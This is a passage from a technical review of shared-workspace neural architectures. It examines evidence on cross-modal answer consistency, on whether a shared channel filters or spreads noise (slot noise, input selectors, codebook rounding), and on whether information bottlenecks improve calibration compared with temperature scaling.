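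In an illustration in their 2025 paper, Maytié and colleagues gave the workspace attributes describing a small red shape and a picture of a shape of a different size and colour. When the two inputs were weighted equally, the workspace produced a shape whose size and colour were halfway between the two. Every module that reads the workspace would receive this compromise, so the modules' outputs could agree with one another but contradict both inputs. A shared space can therefore hide a conflict between its inputs unless the network has a way to detect it.

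### Chained additions

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's addition network is a test of whether a procedure works the same way on every number. With hand-designed modules, the network beat an LSTM and a transformer on most unseen additions. However, the task has only 90 different additions, each a digit from 0 to 9 plus a number from 1 to 9.

The version with handwritten digits aligned images with digits using the same four losses as Devillers and colleagues' workspace. The experimenters supplied the correct order for opening the modules while the increment module learned to add one. The workspace let the network repeat this operation reliably, but when the controller had to find the order itself, it often gave the right answer and then kept adding.

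### Large models with a joint space

Commercial models that accept images and text also process both in one network, though without the cycle losses or a separate workspace. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 of these models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. To exclude reading errors, they counted only questions whose image the model could transcribe perfectly. The share of questions a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, so processing both in one network is evidently not enough to make answers consistent.

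Larger models gave more consistent answers. Agreement was 53.9% for the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights and 75.8% for the one with 12 billion. For Qwen 2.5, it was 64.6% with 7 billion weights and 84.7% with 32 billion. This favours the sceptics' view that scale can supply the benefit, but part of the increase comes from higher accuracy, since two correct answers always agree. A second measure reduces this problem by counting only questions that a model gets right in at least one form. GPT-5-mini failed 8.7% of these in another form.

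van Sprang and colleagues also found that models were more consistent when their internal states for matching text and images were more alike, relative to mismatched ones. That fits the idea behind the contrastive loss. But a correlation across 15 models that also differ in size and training can't show that closer alignment would fix the inconsistency.

An experiment on three newer models that also process audio gives a reason for caution. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave each model matched audio and image versions of multiple-choice questions. They identified three directions in the model's internal state just before the answer from which they could read its choice. Two other directions, mostly separate from these, helped predict whether the audio and image answers would differ.

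Shifting the state along the two predictive directions changed the answers no more than a random shift did. Shifting it along the answer directions for only one kind of input made the answers to the two kinds disagree, while the same shift for both largely preserved agreement. The second result is close to guaranteed, because those directions encode the answer. The first matters more for design, because it means that a mismatch can predict inconsistency even if changing the mismatch doesn't affect consistency. If a loss pulls whole representations together, much of the difference it removes may therefore have no effect on the answer.

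### Paraphrased and repeated questions

No published experiment appears to test whether a workspace-style language system gives the same answer when a question is reworded or repeated. The closest evidence comes from He and Wu, who trained a small language model in which one module has information about who holds each object and three others have information about people's locations, colours and access rights. When the experimenters changed the holder's name in a single broadcast, all three receiving modules gave answers that fitted the new name in 84% of 1,024 cases. So one message can update several answers together, as supporters expect of broadcast. But the test didn't include a network without a workspace or vary the wording of the questions. Repeating a question wouldn't be informative, because this model always outputs its most likely next word and so gives identical answers to identical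 inputs.

A suitable measure already exists for ordinary language-model agents. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines consistency as the share of pairs of answers that agree across different wordings of one question, averaged over questions:

$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{agreeing pairs for question }m}{K_m(K_m-1)/2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $K_m$ is the number of wordings of question $m$. If a system answers "yes" to three wordings and "no" to a fourth, three of the six pairs agree and the score is 0.5. A system that always answers "yes" scores 1, regardless of its accuracy.

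Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, provides a baseline for consistency by giving six ordinary language models the same requests repeatedly, across 19 tasks using software tools. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the models scored 0.87 for their choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the details they entered into those tools. An agent can follow the same plan each time and still book a different date, so a test of a workspace system should compare the details of its actions as well as the plan.

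Such a test would also have to separate the effect of the workspace from that of the training goal, as Devillers and colleagues did for pictures and captions. It would need four language models of equal size, with and without a workspace, and with and without a loss that penalises different answers to paraphrases of a question. If the loss raised agreement equally in both designs, and the workspace did not raise agreement on its own, an ordinary transformer trained with the loss could be just as consistent.

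## Whether a shared channel filters noise or spreads it

The three modules that followed a changed name in He and Wu's broadcast would probably have followed a wrong name just as readily. This suggests that a channel every module reads is a weak point, because an error in it reaches all of them at once. This is a third view, separate from the argument that scale is enough.

### Shared and independent errors

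Suppose ten modules each estimate the distance to a wall, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average of the ten estimates has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32 metres, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Now suppose all ten modules instead read the distance from a shared workspace that is off by 1 metre. They all get the same error, so averaging their estimates doesn't reduce it.

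Voting has the same weakness. If five modules each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five repeat a shared message that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and all five modules agree on each wrong answer.

A workspace can also reduce noise, provided the noise arises before the workspace combines its inputs. Suppose it averages several estimates of one quantity, using weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and $n$ readers then use the result. If all the errors are independent, the average of the readers' results has an error variance of

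$$\sum_i\alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2+\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_i$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the errors that arise in input $i$, in the workspace itself and in each reader, respectively. Adding readers shrinks only the last term, and choosing better weights shrinks only the sum over inputs, which is a tenth of one input's variance when ten equally noisy inputs have equal weights. Neither change reduces $\sigma_c^2$, so whether a workspace filters noise depends on where the noise enters.

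### Noise inside the workspace

The main evidence for the third view comes from *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, in which Yin Jun Phua compares four kinds of small agent in a simulated room:

- The reactive agent has no memory.
- The recurrent agent has a memory of 64 numbers.
- The workspace agent also has four slots of 16 numbers each. The network that chooses its actions reads all the slots directly.
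- The self-model agent has a workspace and a further module that monitors it. This module condenses the recurrent memory, a summary of the workspace and the agent's intended action into a separate code, which the agent uses to rate its confidence.

In each episode of up to 32 steps, an agent sees two brief cues, a colour and an object type. It must remember both while it moves around, then report the colour at one signal and the object type at another. The agents learned by imitating a program that knew the right actions, and the main comparisons cover 20 training runs for each kind of agent. The cues could reach an agent's decisions only through the workspace, so the two agents without a workspace did little better than chance.

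In Experiment 2, Phua removed slots from trained workspace agents. The agents got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes with all four slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none. Some loss was inevitable because the cues had no route other than the slots. The agents had trained with four slots, so this doesn't show that an agent trained with two would fail. In a test with five runs, a simple decoder could still recover a stimulus from the agents' internal states when only one slot was left.

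This workspace puts each new item in the first empty slot and, once the slots are full, overwrites whatever is in one fixed slot. Items don't compete for entry, so distracting stimuli can push out a cue the agent still needs. With four slots, the cue's trace survived four distractors, but with two slots it was gone by the second. A workspace in which items competed for entry might have kept the cue.

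Experiment 3 tested resistance to noise. Phua added random values with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them. The slots' contents have a variance of one, so $\sigma=0.04$ means noise at 4% of the signal's size. The measure was the noise level at which accuracy on the reports fell to 75%:

| Agent | Noise added to | Level at 75% accuracy |
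|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | Slots | About 0.04 |
| Workspace, trained with dropout and weight decay | Slots | 0.033 |
| Workspace, trained with noise in the slots | Slots | 0.035 |
| Workspace and a narrow layer (five runs) | Slots | 0.023 |
| Workspace and self-model | Slots | Above 0.50 |
| Self-model without a workspace (five runs) | Recurrent memory | 0.063 |

The workspace-only agent scored perfectly without noise but close to chance at $\sigma=0.10$. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, didn't help, though both are standard ways to make networks less brittle. The self-model agent still scored over 80% at $\sigma=0.50$. The narrow layer had 64 units, as many as the self-model's code, so a bottleneck alone doesn't explain the difference.

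Phua calls the workspace agent's failure "broadcast-amplification" and attributes it to the action network reading the slots directly, without filtering out the noise. But in one control, the self-model agent's actions also came directly from the slots, bypassing the self-model, and it was still robust. Direct reading therefore can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that self-model agents also learned to predict whether their own next report would be correct. This may have changed what they wrote to the workspace, but the paper does not identify the source of the robustness.

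A rough calculation also suggests that the problem lies in what the workspace-only agent learned, not in sharing itself. If a reader has to distinguish two stored patterns separated by a distance $\Delta$, and always picks the one nearer to what it reads, noise makes it choose wrongly with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 25% error rate at $\sigma=0.04$ corresponds to a distance of about 0.05. But the four slots hold 64 numbers with a variance of one, so two unrelated patterns would typically be about 11 apart. The agent seems either to have stored different cues as almost identical patterns or to have read them very inefficiently. Training with noise should have discouraged both, so it's surprising that it made no difference.

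The experiment is also a weak test of broadcasting, because only the action network reads the workspace in the workspace-only agent. It shows that one network can be very sensitive to noise in its memory, but not that sharing the memory among many modules makes the problem worse. The self-model agent without a workspace fell to the 75% mark at a similarly low noise level. That comparison is hard to interpret because this agent could see the cues directly and scored only 80% without noise, so it had to lose only five points to reach the mark.

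The self-model agent's advantage also varied between training runs. In the five-run comparison with the narrow layer, three self-model agents stayed above 75% throughout, but the other two fell to 75% at an average noise level of 0.167. Those two still tolerated several times as much noise as the workspace alone, but much less than 0.50.

Phua also measured how strongly the slots' contents were linked to one another, as an index of broadcast. Agents with a higher index lost more accuracy on out-of-distribution tests ($r\approx0.39$), but the index explains only about 15% of the variation in those losses. Part of the correlation may also come from the scoring. Phua counted agents without a working workspace as having no broadcast, and those already close to chance, as on the memory task, had little accuracy to lose. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that broadcasting itself causes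 the losses. All these results come from simple grid worlds, where Phua notes that noise has less time to accumulate than it might in richer tasks.

### Choosing between inputs

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues put the noise somewhere else, in the codes of individual inputs before the workspace combines them. They started from the Global Latent Workspace, which gives images, text and other inputs a common format, and added a small selector that decides how much each input counts. If $g_i$ is the code of input $i$ in the common format and there are $n$ inputs, the selector works in three steps:

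1. It combines all the inputs with equal weights: $z^{\text{init}}=\tanh\bigl(\frac1n\sum_i g_i\bigr)$.
2. It computes a query from this first mixture and a key from each input, and turns their match into weights: $\alpha_i=\text{softmax}_i\bigl((Kg_i)\cdot(Qz^{\text{init}})\bigr)$.
3. It combines the inputs again with the new weights: $z=\tanh\bigl(\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\bigr)$.

Training adjusts only the matrices $K$ and $Q$, and every input shares the same $K$.

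Take one number in the code, with a true value of 1.0. A clean picture gives 1.1, and a corrupted description gives −3.0. With equal weights the average is −0.95, and tanh turns it into −0.74, which has the wrong sign. Suppose that the selector gives the picture a score of 4 and the description a score of 0. The weights are then 0.982 and 0.018, so the average is

$$0.982\times1.1+0.018\times(-3.0)\approx1.03$$

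After tanh this is 0.77, and the true value would give 0.76. If the selector had swapped the two scores, the result would have been almost entirely noise. Any noise added to the result after this step would reach every reader, whatever the weights.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues first trained the workspace on clean data, using random weights so that it could handle any mixture. They then froze it and trained the networks that read from it, also on clean data. Finally, they froze those networks too and trained the selector on corrupted data. In each example, two of the three inputs, chosen at random, were noisy. Robustness to noise therefore had to come from the selector, the only part trained on corrupted data.

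They compared this system with two others, GMU and DynMM, which they trained end to end on noisy inputs. GMU weights every feature of an input separately, and DynMM selects among several ways of combining the inputs. On Simple Shapes, the drawings of single shapes, all three systems performed poorly when the noise level differed between training and testing, but the workspace system did best in most of these cases.

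The workspace system's selector has only 4,544 parameters, while DynMM has 92,578 and GMU has 113,340. This comparison understates the workspace system's size, because the networks that read the workspace have another 64,220 parameters, and its pretrained parts have about 100,000 more than those of the other systems. The selector avoids retraining when the noise changes, but it doesn't make the whole system smaller.

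The transfer tests are the most impressive part of the study. In each, the noise was strong enough that a system had to ignore the corrupted inputs to solve the task:

- *New tasks.* The researchers trained the selector on one of five tasks, such as naming the shape's colour, and tested it on the other four. It did almost as well on the new tasks. GMU and DynMM did not transfer well, even with new readout networks trained for each task.
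- *An input type that was never clean in training.* One type of input, such as text, was noisy in every training example, so the selector could have learned to ignore text altogether. When text was sometimes the only clean input in the test, accuracy fell by less than 5%.
- *An input type missing from the selector's training.* The selector trained on two types of input and then received all three. Accuracy rose, because the selector could tell when the new type was clean and make use of it.

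The last two results are possible because the shared matrix $K$ lets the selector apply one rule to every type of input. This works only if the workspace already represents all types in a common format, so the results also support the alignment training.

The evidence from more realistic data is weaker. On MM-IMDb, where systems sort film posters and synopses into 23 overlapping genres, the researchers applied up to four realistic corruptions at once. Even the harshest setting lowered performance by only 7%, which left the selector little to repair. They also ran the standard benchmark without corruption, training the selector together with the workspace. The macro-F1 score was 65.3 with the selector and 60.4 with random weights. CoMM, a rival method that its designers fine-tuned for the task, scored 62.0. But the workspace was trained with the genre labels as a third type of input, while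 CoMM's pretraining did not use them. The comparison with random weights is fairer because both versions had the labels.

### Rounding messages to a codebook

Selection can't remove noise that enters after the inputs are combined, but rounding sometimes can. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, compare this to language: people have different ideas of a cat, but they can all use the same word. Their method cuts each message $h$ into $G$ segments $s_1,\dots,s_G$ and replaces each segment with the nearest of $L$ entries $e_1,\dots,e_L$ in a codebook that all the modules share:

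$$o_i=\underset{j\in\{1,\dots,L\}}{\arg\min}\;\lVert s_i-e_j\rVert,\qquad q(h)=(e_{o_1},\dots,e_{o_G})$$

Cutting messages into segments allows many possible messages with a small codebook. With eight segments and 512 entries, there are $512^8$ possible messages, so a message carries up to 72 bits.

Rounding to the nearest codebook entry removes most small errors but makes a few of them much larger. Suppose a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. If noise shifts a value from 0.10 to 0.20, the value still rounds to 0 and the noise disappears. But if noise shifts a value from 0.45 to 0.55, the value rounds to 1 instead of 0, which turns an error of 0.1 into an error of 1. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the value of 0.10 rounds wrongly about 3 times in 100,000, while the value of 0.45 does so 31% of the time.

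*Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Spitzel and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as a value's distance to the second-nearest codebook entry minus its distance to the nearest. If noise moves the value by less than half the margin, the rounded message can't change. A value of 0.10 has a margin of 0.8, so any shift below 0.4 leaves the message the same, but for 0.45 the limit is 0.05. When the message changes, it can change by as much as the greatest distance between two codebook entries, however small the noise was. The next layer multiplies this jump by at most a fixed factor, which training can keep low.

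Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for rounding. They bound the gap between a network's error on $n$ training examples and its expected error on new examples from the same source. The main quantity in the bound is $G\ln L$ with rounding and $m\ln(4\sqrt{nm})$ without it, where $m$ is the number of values in a message. With $G = 15$ segments, $L = 30$ codebook entries, $m = 100{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, these quantities are about 51 and 1.2 million. For an error between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.05 with rounding and above 7 without it. The larger bound guarantees nothing, because the gap can't exceed 1.

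However, a loose bound means only that this proof can't rule out poor generalisation in unrounded networks. A rounded network with a tight bound can still be inaccurate, since one that sent the same message every time would have a tiny generalisation gap but be useless. The theorem also doesn't cover distribution shift, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

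The experiments do cover it. Liu and colleagues left three existing architectures unchanged apart from rounding the messages between their parts:

- Graph networks, which represent objects as nodes that exchange messages, learned to predict movement in scenes with five objects. Rounding improved their predictions for scenes with two or three. In tests on later stretches of eight Atari games, it raised the average score in all eight, and in five of them the improvement was significant at the 5% level.
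- Recurrent Independent Mechanisms did much better at adding numbers when the test had a different number of meaningless symbols after them, and moderately better at reading digits in images of unfamiliar sizes.
- A transformer went from 76% to 88% on questions about two objects and from 57% to 63% on questions about three. These questions were of the same kind as those in training.

This matched comparison shows that it matters where the rounding happens. Rounding the modules' inputs or internal updates helped less than rounding the messages between them. In graph networks, rounding the individual edge states instead of the combined message gave much worse and more variable results. But the researchers chose tasks in which the parts need to communicate and the content suits discrete symbols, such as whether something blocks an object's path. They acknowledge that rounding can reduce a network's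 expressive power.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) address that drawback by giving a network several codebooks of different sizes and letting it choose one for each message, with a penalty for larger ones. They report better results than with a single codebook on visual reasoning and on tasks where several agents cooperate. Giving the network the option to send a message unrounded also helped in some tasks, so a fixed codebook evidently discards information that matters for some inputs.

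Guo, Spitzel and colleagues tested rounding under both noise and distribution shift. Their network combines a mixture of experts with a codebook, and they retrained it without the codebook as a control. It classifies the items in three networks of linked documents. Averaged over the three, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Test | With codebook | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 87.67 | 86.93 |
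| Randomly deleted features | 85.35 | 84.55 |
| Worst group of unfamiliar items | 80.75 | 79.80 |

The codebook helped in every row, but by about as much on noisy and unfamiliar data as on clean data. The drop from clean to noisy data was 2.3 points with the codebook and 2.4 without it, and the drop from clean data to unfamiliar items was 6.9 points with it and 7.1 without. So rounding made this network slightly better overall but hardly more robust. On a dataset with 237 finely divided categories, rounding lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 90.3%, probably because the codebook removed distinctions that the task needed.

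Rounding can often go wrong in speech systems. Many speech models convert sound into tokens from a codebook before a language model processes it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StableToken*, found that noise too faint to make speech hard to understand could change many of these tokens. With the best existing tokenizer of the same type as theirs, which was trained to transcribe speech, turning the tokens for a noisy recording into those for the clean one took changes equal to 26.2% of the sequence. Transcription training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the right words even if the tokens behind them are unstable.

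Their own tokenizer reduced the figure to 10.2%. It has five parallel branches, each of which turns the sound into a 13-bit code, and a majority vote decides each bit separately. Suppose the right code is 101 and three branches give 100, 111 and 001. All three are wrong, but the vote still gives 101 because each branch got a different bit wrong. Independent errors therefore help inside the channel too, but all five branches read the same internal state, so their errors aren't automatically independent. Song and colleagues therefore trained the branches to agree when a minority of them received a noisy version of the recording.

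### Where the noise enters

Phua's results and those of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues are compatible because they concern different terms of the error formula. The selector reduces input noise by giving bad inputs less weight. Phua's noise enters the slots after the agent has written to them, too late for such a selector to remove it. Neither study tested the other's kind of noise. By the same reasoning, the combined vector in the selector's workspace could be just as fragile as the slots of Phua's agent, and a selector might protect that agent well from a faulty camera.

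Rounding can remove noise from the channel, but only if it happens after the noise enters and the stored patterns are far enough apart. A simple test on Phua's agent would be to round the slots just before the action network reads them. If the agent does store different cues as almost identical patterns, rounding alone would fail, and the agent would have to learn the codebook and the patterns together.

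Noise in the inputs is probably the more common problem in practice. In an ordinary computer, stored numbers don't change at random between writing and reading, although low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. Workspace contents are more likely to be wrong because a module receives an unfamiliar input and writes something misleading. That error enters with the input, so a selector could in principle reduce its weight.

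But the corruption in the selector's tests was mostly random noise or visible damage, whereas a misleading message can look normal. The synopsis of the wrong film is clean text, and rounding would preserve its meaning. To discount it, the selector would have to detect that it doesn't match the poster. The five-point gain on uncorrupted films suggests that the selector's weights can reflect how informative an input is as well as how noisy it is, but the study did not test the selector on well-formed inputs that were false.

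## Whether bottlenecks improve calibration

Noise in the shared channel made Phua's workspace agent fail. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), a compressed code that Alemi and Fischer introduced in 2016, adds noise deliberately, and in early tests this made a classifier less overconfident. A shared workspace may not have the same effect, because a few wide slots can pass on nearly everything they receive without adding noise. The effects of compression and of a shared workspace on calibration are therefore separate questions, and researchers have studied compression much more.

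### The price of information

VIB turns the limit on information into a penalty. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid z)-\beta\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{m(z)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its label and $z$ the code. The formula has four parts:

- The encoder $e(z\mid x)$ gives each input a cloud of possible codes, and the network draws $z$ from it at random.
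- The decoder $q(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label after seeing only the code. The first term rewards high values.
- The marginal $m(z)$ describes how codes are spread over all inputs. If an input's cloud is small and lies where codes are otherwise rare, the second term is large. Its average for one input is the rate, which measures how much the code reveals about that input.
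- The price $\beta$ sets how much each unit of rate costs. At zero, information is free, and if the price is too high, the code ignores the input.

Suppose the code is a single number and $m$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input whose codes have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a rate of about 3.3 bits, compared with 0.7 bits if its codes have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The penalty therefore pushes the clouds towards the centre and widens them, so the clouds of similar classes overlap.

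To classify a picture, the network draws several codes and averages the decoder's probabilities. If one code gives "shirt" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.61, the average is 0.80. With two classes and a linear decoder, a single code halfway between those two codes would give 0.93. Averaging lowers confidence because probabilities can't exceed 1. Moving from the halfway code to the first code raises the probability by only 0.06, while moving the same distance to the second lowers it by 0.32.

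For a picture far from the border between two classes, the draws might give 0.99 and 0.97, which average 0.98. So noise lowers confidence mainly where the label is in doubt, whereas temperature scaling divides every input's scores by the same number. In principle, a noisy code could therefore improve type-2 AUROC as well as ECE. But noise improves calibration only if the network was overconfident without it. If the network labels 93% of pictures like the first one correctly, 0.93 was the better confidence.

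### Early results

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and compressed each picture to three numbers. The VIB network's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. They plotted accuracy against confidence and found that the ordinary network was overconfident and that VIB was better calibrated, but they did not report ECE.

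They also tested how well each network's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The type-2 AUROC was 0.912 for VIB and 0.913 for the ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not improve the separation. They find this unsurprising, since a network with a clear signal of its own errors on familiar data could have learned to use that signal to avoid them.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, varied the strength of compression across 60 models trained on the same dataset. Strongly compressed models, whose codes held about 3.3 bits (just enough to identify one of ten classes), ended training only slightly overconfident. A more weakly compressed model was almost as overconfident as an ordinary network. Calibration also depended on the length of training, because all the networks were underconfident at first and overconfident later. The strongly compressed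 VIB models were noticeably less accurate, but Fischer's own variant, which penalises only information that the label doesn't require, avoided this drop in accuracy.

Neither study measured calibration on shifted data, but Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) did in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*. Invariant risk minimisation trains a network on data from several sources, called environments, and favours features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them. One variant adds an information penalty, $\gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi(x))$, which limits how much the network's features $\Phi(x)$ vary between inputs.

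In the first test, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Only 10% or 20% of the low digits were green in training, but 90% were green in the test, so a network that relied on colour would make confident errors. Ordinary training gave a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) on the test digits than on digits coloured as in training. With the information penalty, the ECE was similar on both sets, and a stronger penalty improved both accuracy and calibration on the test digits.

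On three other datasets, they measured how much ECE varied between environments. Lower numbers mean more even calibration:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Invariance penalty | Invariance and information penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 2.21 | 3.61 | 0.17 |
| PACS (photos, cartoons, sketches, art) | 19.86 | 23.62 | 22.10 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 17.97 | 65.99 | 5.80 |

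The last two columns are the cleanest comparison, and the information penalty lowers the variance on all three datasets. On PACS, though, the improvement is well within the variation between training runs, and the result is still worse than with ordinary training. The variance can also be lowered without compression. A variant that averages a separate classifier for each environment, with no information penalty, had an average variance of 9.22 over the three datasets, compared with 9.36 for the variant with the penalty.

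A model can also be equally miscalibrated everywhere. If it is overconfident by ten points everywhere, the variance of its calibration error is zero. Yoshida and Naganuma acknowledge this and report that models with even calibration were mostly well calibrated. The penalty may work partly by lowering the model's confidence. In the paper's formula, it applies to the network's output scores, and keeping those scores small lowers confidence much as a higher temperature would.

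### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the natural comparison because it needs no new architecture and fits only one number. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) compares temperature scaling with VIB on four datasets of small images and one of heart recordings. The table gives ECE in per cent. Isotonic regression is another correction fitted after training, but it uses a flexible curve instead of a single number.

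| Dataset | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | VIB | Flexible VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.72 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 2.36 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.66 | 1.97 | 1.38 | 2.58 | 1.77 |
| SVHN | 7.06 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Heart recordings | 2.56 | 3.20 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average | 6.04 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.02 |

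VIB removes over 70% of the ordinary network's calibration error at about the same accuracy, which supports the early finding. But temperature scaling calibrates better on all four image datasets and takes far less compute. Kudo and colleagues trained VIB with 15 or more values of $\beta$ per dataset and kept the one with the lowest ECE on held-out examples, so VIB needed held-out data, as temperature scaling does.

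VIB clearly gave the best calibration on the heart recordings, where temperature scaling made calibration worse. The temperature was fitted to held-out recordings from only three people, so it may not have suited the others. VIB's $\beta$ was chosen using the same three people's recordings, which hints that a bottleneck may be less sensitive to differences between people, but this is only one dataset.

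Flexible VIB has the best average. It trains a network once, with a squared-error loss, and sets $\beta$ afterwards. Substituting the paper's formulas into one another gives the output scores as

$$(1-\beta)\,L^{\top}h(x)+\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}\,L^{\top}\varepsilon$$

where $h(x)$ is the trained network's output, $L$ is a fixed matrix and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The factor $1-\beta$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta=0.5$ halves the scores. Flexible VIB is therefore temperature scaling plus noise. Its lead over ordinary temperature scaling could come from the noise or from the squared-error loss, because the ordinary network had a different loss. A matched control would fit a temperature to the squared-error network and leave out the noise.

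There is little evidence on larger problems. *Variational Classification* (2023) describes a related classifier with a hidden random variable. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it had a lower ECE than an ordinarily trained classifier at comparable accuracy, without correction on held-out data. This shows that a change in training can replace some of the later correction, but not that it works better than the correction. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of VIB and temperature scaling on the full ImageNet.

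### Shifted data and ensembles

Temperature scaling sets its one number using familiar data, which is a well-known weakness. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested image classifiers on 80 combinations of corruption and intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under small shifts, but the ECE rose considerably as the shift grew. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, did best under large shifts.

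Alemi and colleagues suggest that VIB's noisy codes work like an ensemble of decoders. The comparison is limited because every code comes from the same encoder. If the encoder places an unfamiliar kind of sandal deep among the codes for trainers, the decoder predicts "trainer" from every sampled code, and the average prediction stays confident. Separately trained networks are more likely to encode the sandal differently from one another.

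Experiments with dropout support this doubt. If dropout stays on after training, random units switch off while the network answers, and averaging many of these answers resembles averaging over noisy codes. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) rates such methods by the number of separate networks that would together do equally well. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, averaging 100 dropout answers was equivalent to using 1.4 networks.

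*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that dropout's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.021 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.251 on the most corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 57.8%. Ensembles of separate networks were the best calibrated on both sets of images. Dropout disturbs the whole network, while VIB disturbs only the code, so VIB might do better or worse. Finding out would require testing it against ensembles.

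*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared the ECE of ensembles on familiar and shifted data with the trend for single models, much as Taori and colleagues did for accuracy. Ensembles were somewhat better than the trend on one pair of datasets, but their results overlapped heavily with those of single models on the other two pairs.

A more basic problem is that many newer image models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Averaging over noisy codes would lower ConvNeXt's confidence further and make its calibration on familiar images worse. Temperature scaling can raise confidence as well as lower it, and it cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

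Under shift, the newer models' ECE fell, because corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence and so cancelled some of their underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the drop in accuracy. At the worst level of corruption, scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034 compared with no scaling. A bottleneck that lowers confidence might help such a model on badly corrupted images after scaling, but nobody has shown that it does.

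Language models may offer more room for improvement. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that overconfidence was still the main calibration failure in models trained on human preferences. But the calibration results for information bottlenecks come from small classifiers.

### Confidence in Phua's agents

For shared workspaces, the main evidence is Experiment 1 in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*. An agent sees one of two cues through noise and moves to one of two zones to report which cue it saw. On half the trials, it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins or loses a point, and lower confidence counts as declining to bet.

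Across 20 training runs, agents with a workspace and a self-model were 88.5% accurate and had a type-2 AUROC of 0.92. When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros in the same trained agents, accuracy barely changed, to 88.2%, but the AUROC fell to exactly 0.50.

This drop follows from the design. The confidence output could read only the self-model, so without the self-model it received the same input on every trial. It therefore always gave a confidence of about 0.54, which can't rank right answers above wrong ones. The high score of the intact agents is also less surprising given that a separate training loss taught the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own report would be correct.

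The comparison also can't show what a workspace contributes, because both versions have one. In another test, Phua kept the self-model and switched off the workspace, and the AUROC fell to 0.49. But if the agent lost the cue along with the workspace, it was guessing, and no confidence signal could have separated its right guesses from its wrong ones. A fair test would train the same confidence output on an agent that has no workspace but can still see the cue.

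Even the self-model may not be essential. A standard compression method that keeps the directions of greatest variation had an AUROC within about five points of the self-model's. In one run where the self-model failed, a simple linear readout of the workspace predicted correctness better than the self-model did.

Phua calls these results "metacognitive calibration", but AUROC measures only ranking. The agents without a self-model were right 88% of the time at a confidence of 0.54, which implies an ECE of about 0.34. Reporting a constant confidence of 0.88 would have removed nearly all of that error without changing the AUROC.

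A method can also do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. When *CALIBER* (2026) compared ways of training language models to state their confidence, some methods ranked failures slightly better than the paper's own method but had a higher calibration error. Phua gives no ECE for the intact agents, so we can't tell from an AUROC of 0.92 whether a confidence of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right.

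### Detecting unfamiliar images with slots

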